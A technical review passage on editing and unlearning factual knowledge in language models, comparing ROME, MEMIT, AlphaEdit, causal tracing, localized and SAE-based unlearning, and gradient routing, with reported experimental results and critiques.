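### Thousands of edits with MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its side effects add up. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that it began to degrade at 32 edits. Their method, MEMIT, inserts a whole batch at once:

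Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

K₁ and V₁ contain the new keys and values, and C₀ is a weighted estimate of the covariance of the old keys. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME and MEMIT have the same goal, but ROME requires the new value exactly while MEMIT allows a small error. MEMIT also spreads the change over a range of layers identified by causal tracing (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% after 10,000 ROME edits.

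Applying edits one after another is harder. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that both methods slowly damage other facts until the model breaks down, although MEMIT loses just over a third as many of its earlier edits as the other method. Even edits in the same batch can conflict. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), some failed edits began to work after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper suggests that fine-tuning erased other edits that had been suppressing them. For example, an edit towards "Russian" may have suppressed "English", the target of another edit.

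*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects old facts by restricting the directions in which the matrix can change. It multiplies the change Δ by a projection P chosen so that PK₀ = 0, where K₀ contains the keys to preserve. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, so the preserved keys keep their values exactly. In the two-dimensional example, protecting (0.6, 0.8) leaves only the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) free. If we ignore a term that AlphaEdit adds to keep changes small, the new matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) as required and keeps the value for (0.6, 0.8), but it changes the value for (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). Protecting (0, 1) as well would leave no direction in which to make the edit.

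Fang and colleagues compute K₀ from 100,000 facts, whose keys leave almost no direction completely unused, even in a matrix with thousands of dimensions. They therefore treat directions in which the keys barely vary as unused, which makes the guarantee approximate. After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, success fell to 48–49% in all four models they tested, which is about chance level. At 10,000 edits, it returned to 98% in GPT-J, but they could not tell whether this recovery was real. The method also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream, which may break the assumption that the effect of a weight change reaches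 the stream unaltered. The edited models wrote incoherent text even where the probability scores were high, although a fault in the published code might be partly responsible.

### Tests that resemble normal use

Comparing the probabilities of two answers is a lenient test, because the model might actually write a third. Many evaluations also use teacher forcing, which feeds the correct answer into the model while it predicts that answer (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026). This prevents a mistake on one token from affecting the next. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method scored lower when models generated their answers normally.

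A changed fact should also change whatever follows from it. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should name that person as the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) reports that ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer to 96% of direct questions but to none of the questions that identified the subject indirectly. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 99% and 4%. ROME's key comes from the subject's name, so a prompt that never mentions Prince may not activate it.

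*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) examined failures of this kind for ROME and for a method that states the new fact in the prompt. In at least 68% of the sampled failures, the edit introduced a new error rather than leaving the old answer in place.

### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues compared tracing results with editing results, each averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them fact by fact. If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, and that is the right place to change it, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than a fact with a weak effect at that layer.

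They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability returned when they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers. Many facts had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The team then used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase:

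rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the scores each factor could explain:

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
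| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds almost nothing to predictions of ROME's score. This is partly because the task was easy. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so there was little variation among facts for tracing to predict. The poor results at layer 28 presumably account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects instead. It also held on GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with different numbers of restored layers, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero.

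They then looked for a kind of edit that tracing might predict better, and compared five tasks:

- Error injection replaces the true answer with a false one, as in the main experiment.
- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer that it gives when noise hides the subject.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer.
- Fact amplification raises it.
- Fact forcing makes the model give the true answer even when noise hides the subject.

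For each task, they tried ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one or five layers. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points, compared with at most 1.5 in the other tasks. Fact forcing has little practical use, but it is the task most like causal tracing, because both start from a noisy subject and try to restore the true answer. Even for this task, an editor would do better to ignore the tracing results and always choose an early-to-middle layer.

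The most relevant result for removal is the one on fact erasure, where tracing did not show where to edit to make the model stop giving an answer. However, Hase and colleagues judged erasure by the probability of the answer, so their experiment cannot show which layer to change to remove the stored fact itself.

### One good layer for nearly every fact

If the layer matters so much more than the individual fact, a single layer might work for all facts. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested this by editing each fact at every layer of three models. On CounterFact, editing GPT-2 XL at the best fixed layer was 98.7% accurate, compared with 100% when they chose the best layer for each fact. On biographical texts in Gemma 3 12B, the best fixed layer reached 85.4% and the best layer for each fact reached 93.0%, while the layer that causal tracing selected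 reached only 68.2%. The best layers differed between models but stayed much the same across datasets.

Datta and colleagues edit the layer where the model's gradients for the old and new answers are most alike. This usually led to better edits than choosing the layer by tracing. Tracing still beat a random choice of layer, so its results averaged over many facts contain some information about where a model is easy to edit.

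This may also explain a result that seems to contradict Hase and colleagues. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits were better and more specific at the layers and words with larger average tracing effects. An average can identify a suitable region of the network without predicting which layer suits a particular fact. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so the researchers chose layers by testing them.

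The traced layer for a single fact can depend on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives examples in which three sentences about the Eiffel Tower trace to layers 12, 16 and 20, and two about the Space Needle trace to layers 14 and 18. These are only a few cases, but if a fact were stored in one fixed place, rephrasing the question should not change the traced layer.

### Why an edit can succeed somewhere else

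Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have stored. In the earlier example, three components together gave "Seattle" a score of 6, and the next-highest city scored 3. If that city is Paris, an edit in another layer that adds 4 to its score makes it the answer, by 7 to 6, without changing any source of "Seattle". ROME is well suited to this because it chooses v* by its effect on the final answer, so the search can raise the score of "Paris" enough to outweigh whatever the other layers contribute. The new value replaces the edited layer's old output for that key, but any copy of the fact in another layer survives.

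This account fits what Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured, that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that the layer can store the new fact but doesn't show that it stored the old one. Hase and colleagues find such flexibility surprising, though, because arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model. Later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so where information enters the stream should matter.

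Tracing and editing may also test different things. Tracing identifies activations that carry information about the answer when the rest of the input is noisy, while editing changes weights to alter the answer on a normal input. The fact-forcing result supports this explanation, since the link grew stronger when the edit also used a noisy input. But it grew only slightly, so the difference in inputs cannot be the whole reason.

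A third possibility is that facts do have particular locations and causal tracing measures them badly. Restoring five layers together blurs the result, and the examples in *KnowledgeDebugger* suggest it is unstable. Hase and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by repeating their analysis on facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and they got nearly identical results.

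Causal tracing still has some use under any of these explanations, because it correctly pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average. But many studies had changed a component they had located and treated the resulting change in behaviour as proof of the location. Hase and colleagues' results undermine that argument, because the same edit might have worked as well elsewhere.

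### Looking at the model after the edit

Cao, Wang and Schütze started from the edited model instead of the original one. For every attention and MLP layer, they measured how much its output c changes the log-probability of an answer y when it joins the residual stream h at the prompt's last token:

contribution = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

They obtained these probabilities with the logit lens, then subtracted each layer's contribution in the original model from its contribution in the edited one. They did this for GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, using about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each of four methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning, and putting the new fact in the prompt.

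In successful edits, the new answer gained most of its support from attention in the middle to late layers. MLP layers added little support in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in Llama 2. In the middle layers, attention and MLP outputs both reduced support for the old answer. All four methods showed broadly the same pattern, even though they intervene in different places.

ROME changes an MLP layer and no attention weights, so the large role of attention does not mean that the new fact is stored in attention weights. ROME's new value appears at the subject's last token and can reach the end of the prompt, where Cao and colleagues measured contributions, only through attention. Their result therefore fits the earlier account of recall, in which the model looks up the fact at the subject and later attention layers extract it.

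The reduced support for the old answer is harder to interpret. A layer's contribution can fall because it no longer promotes "Seattle" or because it now suppresses "Seattle", and the subtraction gives the same result in both cases. Log-probabilities also depend on the competing answers. If Seattle and Paris were the only options in the example above, raising the score for "Paris" from 3 to 7 would lower the log-probability of "Seattle" from −0.05 to −1.31, even though the score for "Seattle" stayed at 6. Some of the apparent suppression could be a side effect of promoting the new answer.

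Cao and colleagues also tested whether the layers they had identified could control the answer. Without changing any weights, they shifted the activations of GPT-2 XL towards those produced by prompts for the new answer. Shifting the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer in 98% of 120 cases, compared with 18% for layers 0 to 25. Shifting the MLP outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced it in only 3%. Examining edited models had thus led them to an effective place to intervene, at least for single facts in these two older models. However, everything the model had stored about the old answer remained in its weights.

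## Unlearning confined to the located weights

An edit can make a model answer "Paris" and leave everything it stored about Seattle in place. Unlearning is supposed to remove the old knowledge, so it may depend more on which weights change. Researchers test this by letting training update only a chosen part of the network:

θ ← θ − η · M ⊙ ∇L

Here θ contains all the weights, η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the unlearning loss. The mask M is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If location matters, a mask that selects the located weights should work better than one that selects the same number of weights at random.

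### Lookup layers and traced layers

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) compared several such masks in three open models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They used the sports of 1,567 athletes and CounterFact facts for which a model gave the right answer a probability above 50%. They started from the two-stage account of recall, in which MLP layers look up a subject's attributes and later components extract the one needed to answer the question. They expected changes to the lookup stage to be harder to get around, because an attacker may find another way to extract a fact that is still in the residual stream.

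For the athletes, they trained probes to read the sport after each layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. CounterFact answers don't fall into a few classes that a probe could learn, so they used path patching twice instead, first to find the components with a large direct effect on the answer, then to find the MLPs that contributed most to the answer through those components.

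They compared these lookup MLPs with randomly chosen components and with components chosen by output tracing, their term for methods that score a component by its effect on the final answer. They tested two such methods, causal tracing and attribution patching, which is a faster approximation of causal tracing. All these selections covered the same number of weights. Two larger baselines trained every MLP layer or the whole model.

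In one task, Guo and colleagues tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. They tested the result with the prompt used in training and with multiple-choice questions that offered four sports, so random guessing would score 25%. They used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to measure side effects on general knowledge.

| Weights trained | "Basketball" on the training prompt | Right sport for other athletes | "Basketball" in multiple choice | MMLU |
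|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Training the traced components made the models rarely or never complete the sentence with "basketball", but they still chose it in most multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup MLPs reduced this to 11% of the questions. Training the whole model also worked fairly well but did slightly more damage to other knowledge.

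The random mask is not a fair comparison in this task, because the model trained with it unlearned hardly anything, even on the training prompt. Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended strongly on the mask, but they searched for it with only three masks. For the random mask, they used the rate that suited causal tracing.

A score of 11% is also below the score expected from guessing by a model that had never learned the players' sport. The loss keeps lowering the probability of "basketball", so training can go past removing what the model learned and make it avoid the word. Judged by how close the score is to chance, the model with all its MLPs trained did best.

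In another task, the researchers edited the model to link 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sports. Only edits to the lookup MLPs carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, and they led the other methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport. On CounterFact, lookup edits also did best in multiple choice and had slightly fewer side effects on neighbouring facts.

### What the edited models still encoded

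To test whether the edited models still stored the athletes' true sports, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned them on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Learning one athlete's sport gives a model little information about another's, so a large improvement on the second half suggests that the edit had left the knowledge in the model. As much as 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits to traced components, compared with only about 20% after edits to lookup MLPs. Because there were only three sports to choose from, guessing alone could account for the 20%.

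They also trained probes to identify the sports of unedited athletes, then applied them to the edited ones. After they edited traced components, the probes still found the original sport almost 100% of the time in some early layers. After they edited lookup MLPs, the probes found it least often and detected the new sport earlier. But at each layer the probes report only the highest-scoring sport, so if an activation encoded the new sport twice as strongly as the old one, they would miss the old one.

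The lookup MLPs had no clear advantage in several settings:

- On the prompt format used in training, edits with the different masks worked about equally well.
- When the researchers changed every player of one sport to golf, most masks gave similar results, with lookup slightly ahead in multiple choice. Relearning restored all the accuracy whichever weights they had edited, because a model retrained on half the basketball players can reasonably generalise to the rest.
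- On CounterFact, no edited model relearned more than 7% of the answers, so the test could hardly separate the masks.
- When they edited CounterFact facts in four successive batches, random components did better than lookup MLPs on reworded prompts.
- In the relearning test on individual athletes, random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model were competitive with the lookup MLPs. The same was true of the probe results in Gemma-2-9B, except for random components.

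There is therefore stronger evidence that output tracing is a poor guide than that the lookup MLPs are the only good place to intervene. An unrestricted update also changes the lookup MLPs, and a random selection of MLPs may include some of them.

Guo and colleagues argue that tracing fails because it favours the extraction stage. That explanation fits attribution patching well, but causal tracing less well. When they edited 16 CounterFact facts, the attribution patching mask covered 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs but only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. The causal tracing mask covered 30% of the extraction MLP weights and 36% of the lookup MLP weights.

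To see which weights an edit would use, the researchers trained a second mask that could only set weights to zero. Within the components chosen by causal tracing, the mask zeroed 0.15% of the extraction MLPs' weights and 0.13% of the lookup MLPs'. That difference seems too small to explain why edits to these components were so easy to undo.

### Random weights against located weights

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found no benefit from choosing the located weights. They tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on TOFU's invented authors, with 10% of the data as the forget set. They selected value vectors, the key-value account's term for the rows of an MLP layer's second matrix.

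They ranked these vectors with three published methods. The first, Activations, multiplies a vector's length by the strength of its coefficient while the model processes the answer. MemFlex selects vectors whose forget-set gradients are large and point in a different direction from their retain-set gradients. WAGLE estimates how much a weight contributes to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for interfering with the retain set. They applied NPO to the top 10% of vectors from each ranking and to a random 10%.

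Stronger unlearning usually does more damage, so comparing two models at arbitrary levels of unlearning can mislead. Lee and colleagues therefore mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5%, from no unlearning to full unlearning. For each mixture they measured extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. If it must be given the first quarter, the extraction strength is 0.75. They then plotted how low extraction strength was on the forget set against how high it was on the retain set. A larger area under this curve means a better trade-off.

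Their second measure was TOFU's forget quality when the model still had 95% of its original utility. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference, and values closer to zero are better.

| Vectors trained | Area, Llama | Area, OLMo | Forget quality, Llama | Forget quality, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 | −14.9 | −14.1 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 | −16.8 | −14.4 |
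| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 | −16.0 | −16.5 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 | −16.6 | −15.2 |

The random vectors did best in every column. WAGLE is designed to select individual weights, so Lee and colleagues also tested it that way, training the top 80% of weights, and it again did worse than a random 80% on both measures. With only 5% of the vectors, or with RMU in place of NPO, WAGLE's area was larger by 0.005 but its forget quality was lower.

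These results might only mean that the three methods choose the wrong weights. In an ordinary model nobody can check this, because, as *LACUNA* (2026) points out, scoring one attribution method against another shows only whether they agree. Lee and colleagues therefore decided in advance where the knowledge would go:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set alone. This model also served as the reference.
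2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set, so everything the model learned from it went into this region.
3. They unlearned the forget set by training either the same region or another random 10% that did not overlap with it.

They repeated this with five random seeds, four unlearning objectives and both models. The planted region did better on nine of the 16 average scores and the other region on seven. Every p-value was above 0.3, so no difference was close to statistical significance. A similar test on invented personal records, such as phone numbers and email addresses, gave areas of 0.482 for the planted region and 0.473 for the other.

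The four objectives are computed from a model's final outputs or its activations at one layer, so training with them might make poor use of the right location. To check, Lee and colleagues trained the Llama model to reproduce the reference's MLP outputs at every layer. Even then, training the other region could bring the model about as close to the reference as training the planted one.

An MLP layer adds up its value vectors, so a vector that is active on the same prompt as a planted one can learn to cancel it. A new prompt that activates only the planted vector could then bring the answer back.

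When Lee and colleagues trained the other region, the planted weights kept the exact values they had after learning the forget set. So a model can stop giving an answer without any change to the weights that learned it. The team did not test whether such a model would relearn the answer faster.

They also planted the knowledge in a region scattered at random through the MLP layers, rather than where ordinary training would have put it. They acknowledge that the result may not carry over to models trained with all their weights free to change.

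### How both results can hold

Guo and colleagues also found little difference between masks when they tested with the prompt format used in training. They did find differences with multiple-choice questions, relearning and probes, none of which Lee and colleagues used. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other on any test they share.

The two studies also located different kinds of weights. Guo and colleagues selected whole MLP layers at the stage where the model looks up a subject. The three rankings that Lee and colleagues compared pick individual vectors and do not separate lookup from extraction. The Activations ranking uses activity recorded while the model processes the answer, which is where the two-stage account places extraction, so by Guo and colleagues' reasoning it should be a poor guide to which weights to edit.

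The tasks also differ. An athlete's sport is a single word that the model learned in pretraining, whereas TOFU's answers are sentences about invented people, learned in a short fine-tuning run, and a model may recall them differently. Even for one dataset, the selected weights depend on the training objective. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) selected two equally large sets of weights for data derived from TOFU, one for NPO and one for SimNPO. Their Jaccard overlap was only about 0.14, meaning that of the weights in at least one set, about 14% were in both.

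A plausible reading is that many sets of weights can suppress an answer, but fewer can make it hard to recover. Similarly, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) links resistance to relearning with updates concentrated on weights that matter for the forget set but not the retain set, rather than with the total size of the update. One could test this directly by fine-tuning Lee and colleagues' two groups of models and comparing how quickly the planted answers return.

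### Editing concept directions in the weights

Editing whole layers or value vectors still changes many weights that serve other purposes. PISCES, the method introduced in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025), instead uses a sparse autoencoder to choose which directions within the value vectors to edit. It permanently changes the weights without gradient training.

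An autoencoder normally decomposes activations. But an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so the same features can describe the vectors themselves. To erase Harry Potter, for example, PISCES takes these steps:

1. Project each feature onto the vocabulary and keep those whose top or bottom words clearly concern Harry Potter. A person checks the list, and the method drops any feature whose removal harms general knowledge.
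2. Decompose every value vector into features and select the vectors that contain a chosen feature strongly enough.
3. In those vectors, replace the feature's strength with −μ times its highest strength in any value vector, then convert the result back into weights. The sign is reversed where the neuron normally acts in the opposite direction.

The method edits only the selected vectors because the autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, and small errors in every vector would add up.

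Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared PISCES with MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RMU and ELM, which trains a low-rank adapter to change the model's predictions about the concept. They chose each method's settings from 100 combinations. To test relearning, they fine-tuned the edited models on text about the concept after filtering out sentences that might answer the test questions. The table gives scores as a percentage of the original model's, first for Gemma and then for Llama.

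| Method | Questions on the concept | Questions on similar topics | MMLU | Questions on the concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 73.6 | 40.1 / 77.2 | 57.0 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
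| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |

On Llama, RMU and PISCES were almost equal in forgetting and side effects. They differed mainly in relearning, where the model edited with RMU regained nearly everything it had forgotten and the one edited with PISCES regained about two thirds. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES did, but the model had lost over 40% of its MMLU performance. A badly damaged model can therefore also resist relearning, so the relearning column is meaningful only alongside the others.

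After editing with PISCES, fine-tuning on text that left out the answers still restored more than half of the original performance in both models, so much of the knowledge had probably survived. Some of the recovery could also have come from inference, and measuring how much would require a comparison with a model that had never learned the concept.

The method also does more than delete a feature. Setting the feature's strength to zero would delete it, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues searched settings with μ between 4 and 50. If the feature's highest strength in any vector is 1, its strength in the edited vectors is between −4 and −50, whereas it would presumably be near zero in a model that had never learned about Harry Potter. The edited vectors therefore push against the concept, and this push can outweigh other sources of the concept that the method left alone. The scores combine the effects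 of deleting the feature and pushing against the concept.

PISCES worked best when the autoencoder had clear features for a concept, as it did for golf and baseball, and less well for uranium. It also does not cover attention weights. Its vocabulary projection is less reliable in early layers, so a search based on output words could miss features there. These early layers include the lookup layers that Guo and colleagues selected for the athletes.

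### FeatureErase

Chen and colleagues, who had compared features with neurons on factual questions, developed FeatureErase, another method that changes weights permanently. It switches on one autoencoder feature at a time and finds the MLP neurons most strongly involved in that feature's direction. It then sets the corresponding weights in the layer's second matrix to zero.

They tested the method on 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, each worded in six ways. They fine-tuned two Gemma 2 models on these facts, then tried to erase the facts from the models. For comparison, they located individual neurons for each fact and set all of those neurons' output weights to zero.

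After FeatureErase, the models failed to give the private answer about 80% of the time, compared with about 65% for the neuron method. The gap was much wider when the questions were reworded, at about 70% for FeatureErase and 25% for the neuron method, so the neuron method had mostly blocked particular wordings. After the neuron method, the models could answer only about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with about 70% after FeatureErase. The relative change in perplexity was about 0.1 with FeatureErase and 0.3 with the neuron method.

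Features did better than neurons on these figures, but a score of 70% on unrelated questions still implies considerable damage if the models could answer most of them before. Chen and colleagues measured performance on the original questions, rewordings and unrelated questions, as well as perplexity. None of these four measures involves relearning, so they can't show whether the private facts would return after fine-tuning.

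### Training against features or clamping them

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) also changes the weights, but by fine-tuning instead of a direct edit. It selects features that are active much more often and more strongly on text about the target than on harmless text from the same field. It then trains a low-rank adapter to lower those features' activity on the target text. Other loss terms keep activations on harmless text close to the original and preserve fluent writing.

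On the hazardous biology questions in WMDP, CRISP reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 68.3% to 30.9%, and RMU reduced it to 34.5%. Accuracy on ordinary biology fell from 76.8% to 74.1% with CRISP and to 67.8% with RMU. On Gemma-2-2B, RMU brought accuracy on the hazardous questions slightly lower than CRISP did, to 27.8% against 29.7%, but it again reduced accuracy on ordinary biology more. All four hazardous biology scores after unlearning are fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

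A low multiple-choice score doesn't show that the knowledge is hard to relearn. The training objective also measures the target knowledge only through the selected features, so training can satisfy it by moving the knowledge to a direction the autoencoder doesn't capture.

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and alter activations each time the model runs. Farrell and colleagues (2024) use the simplest version, which sets chosen features to a negative value wherever they become active. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses the same procedure. It scores each autoencoder by the lowest accuracy on hazardous biology that the procedure can reach while MMLU accuracy stays above 99%.

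Harmless text can activate the same features, so clamping them everywhere has side effects. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, therefore made the clamp depend on the whole input. Their system calculates

ρ(x) = number of tokens that activate a chosen feature / total number of tokens

and intervenes only if ρ exceeds a threshold, such as the value that 95% of retain-set texts stay below. If it does, the system clamps the features at every token. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also uses conditional clamping to reduce side effects.

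Muhamed and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on the 522 hazardous biology questions that it originally answered correctly regardless of the order of the options. The table shows the lowest accuracy each method reached on these questions while keeping at least 99% of the original MMLU accuracy.

| Method | What changes | Accuracy on hazardous biology |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | Weights | 98.0% |
| RMU | Weights | 50.0% |
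| Farrell and colleagues' clamp | Activations | 59.2% |
| Conditional clamp | Activations | 29.6% |

Muhamed and colleagues also report that the conditional clamp resists relearning better than gradient-based methods. But a clamp can keep blocking an answer after fine-tuning even if the model's weights encoded it all along. Someone with a copy of the weights can undo the unlearning by running the model without the clamp.

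The model may still be able to produce the correct answer while the clamp is in place. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) examined 91 cases in which clamping had changed a correct answer about hazardous biology to a wrong one. An optimiser that adjusted the residual stream after the clamp restored almost all the correct answers without reactivating the clamped features. Because the optimiser's target was the correct option, it could have forced some of these answers without drawing on stored knowledge. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model can produce the answer without the clamped features than that it still stores the knowledge.

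## Experiments with knowledge planted in known weights

In an ordinary model, researchers can score a localisation method only against another one. *LACUNA* calls this circular, since the two methods could agree and both be wrong. Testing whether an edit works at a location doesn't solve this, because Hase and colleagues found that edits work almost equally well at most layers.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by first choosing the weights and then training the model to store knowledge in them. Lee and colleagues used this design to compare unlearning in two places. Other teams have used it to test localisation methods, examine which weights unlearning changes, and make knowledge easier to delete.

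### Directing what a model learns into chosen weights

Localised unlearning applies one mask to every update. Gradient masking instead lets the mask depend on the example x:

θ ← θ − η · m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x)

Text about one person can have its own mask, while ordinary text trains the whole model.

The mask limits which weights training can change, but the model still uses all its weights to make a prediction. Take a model with two weights, a and b, that outputs a + b. Both weights start at 1, so the output is 2. We then train the model to output 4, using a mask that lets only b change.

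| Model | a | b (planted) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After planting | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Unlearned by changing b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unlearned by changing a | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Both unlearned models output 2 again, but in the last one, weight b still has its learned value and weight a cancels it. We can tell the two models apart by looking at the weights because we know where the new knowledge was stored.

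*Gradient Routing*, by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), introduced a general form of this technique. They masked activations instead of weights. A masked activation keeps its value when the model makes a prediction, but during training no gradient passes back through it to the weights that produced it. They aimed to gather unwanted knowledge in a region they could later delete.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small transformer on children's stories and gave it some extra MLP neurons. They directed what it learned from stories about forests and trees towards those neurons, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed more knowledge of forests than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. When all of them were labelled, leaving them out produced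 the model that was hardest to retrain on forests. After correcting for the general damage that deletion caused, they found their method about as robust as RMU.

The team attributes the advantage with partial labels to an effect they call absorption. Neurons trained on the labelled stories also become active on unlabelled ones and help predict them, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. Absorption can also cause a region to store more than the team routed to it. When they routed only the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream, that entry also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. In a larger model, they routed 20 words related to virology to one region. Deleting the region initially harmed predictions on ordinary web text more than on virology text. Only after some repair training was the harm greater on virology text.

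In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) masked the gradients of the weights instead of masking activations. Masking activations disturbs the gradients that reach other weights and still lets the unwanted text change the second matrix of an MLP layer. Shilov and colleagues also switched off the designated weights while the model trained on some of the text it was meant to retain, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.

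They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia with this method applied to biology, then deleted the designated weights. The table shows how much biology text each model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted such text as well as a baseline model.

| How biology was removed | Tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Biology articles left out of training | 85 million |
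| Biology and related subjects left out of training | 92 million |
| Biology trained into designated weights, then deleted | 92 million |

By this measure, deleting the designated weights worked as well as never training the model on the articles. This is good evidence that deleting the weights where knowledge is stored can erase it. But the model was prepared for the deletion throughout its training, which took about 6% more computation. An auditor who receives a finished model without this preparation has no such region to delete.

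### How well localisation methods find planted neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, had already used planted knowledge to test methods for locating knowledge in trained models. They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which were too recent to be in the models' training data. For each sentence, they randomly selected 1% or 0.1% of the MLP value vectors and trained only those until the model could recite the sentence. A localisation method should then pick out the neurons whose vectors they had trained.

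They compared five methods. The first two were Activations, a ranking that Lee and colleagues later used, and integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons. A third, Zero-Out, switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model reproduces the sentence. The last two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. Both search for a small set of neurons that is enough to reproduce the sentence, and Hard Concrete also pushes each neuron to be fully on or off.

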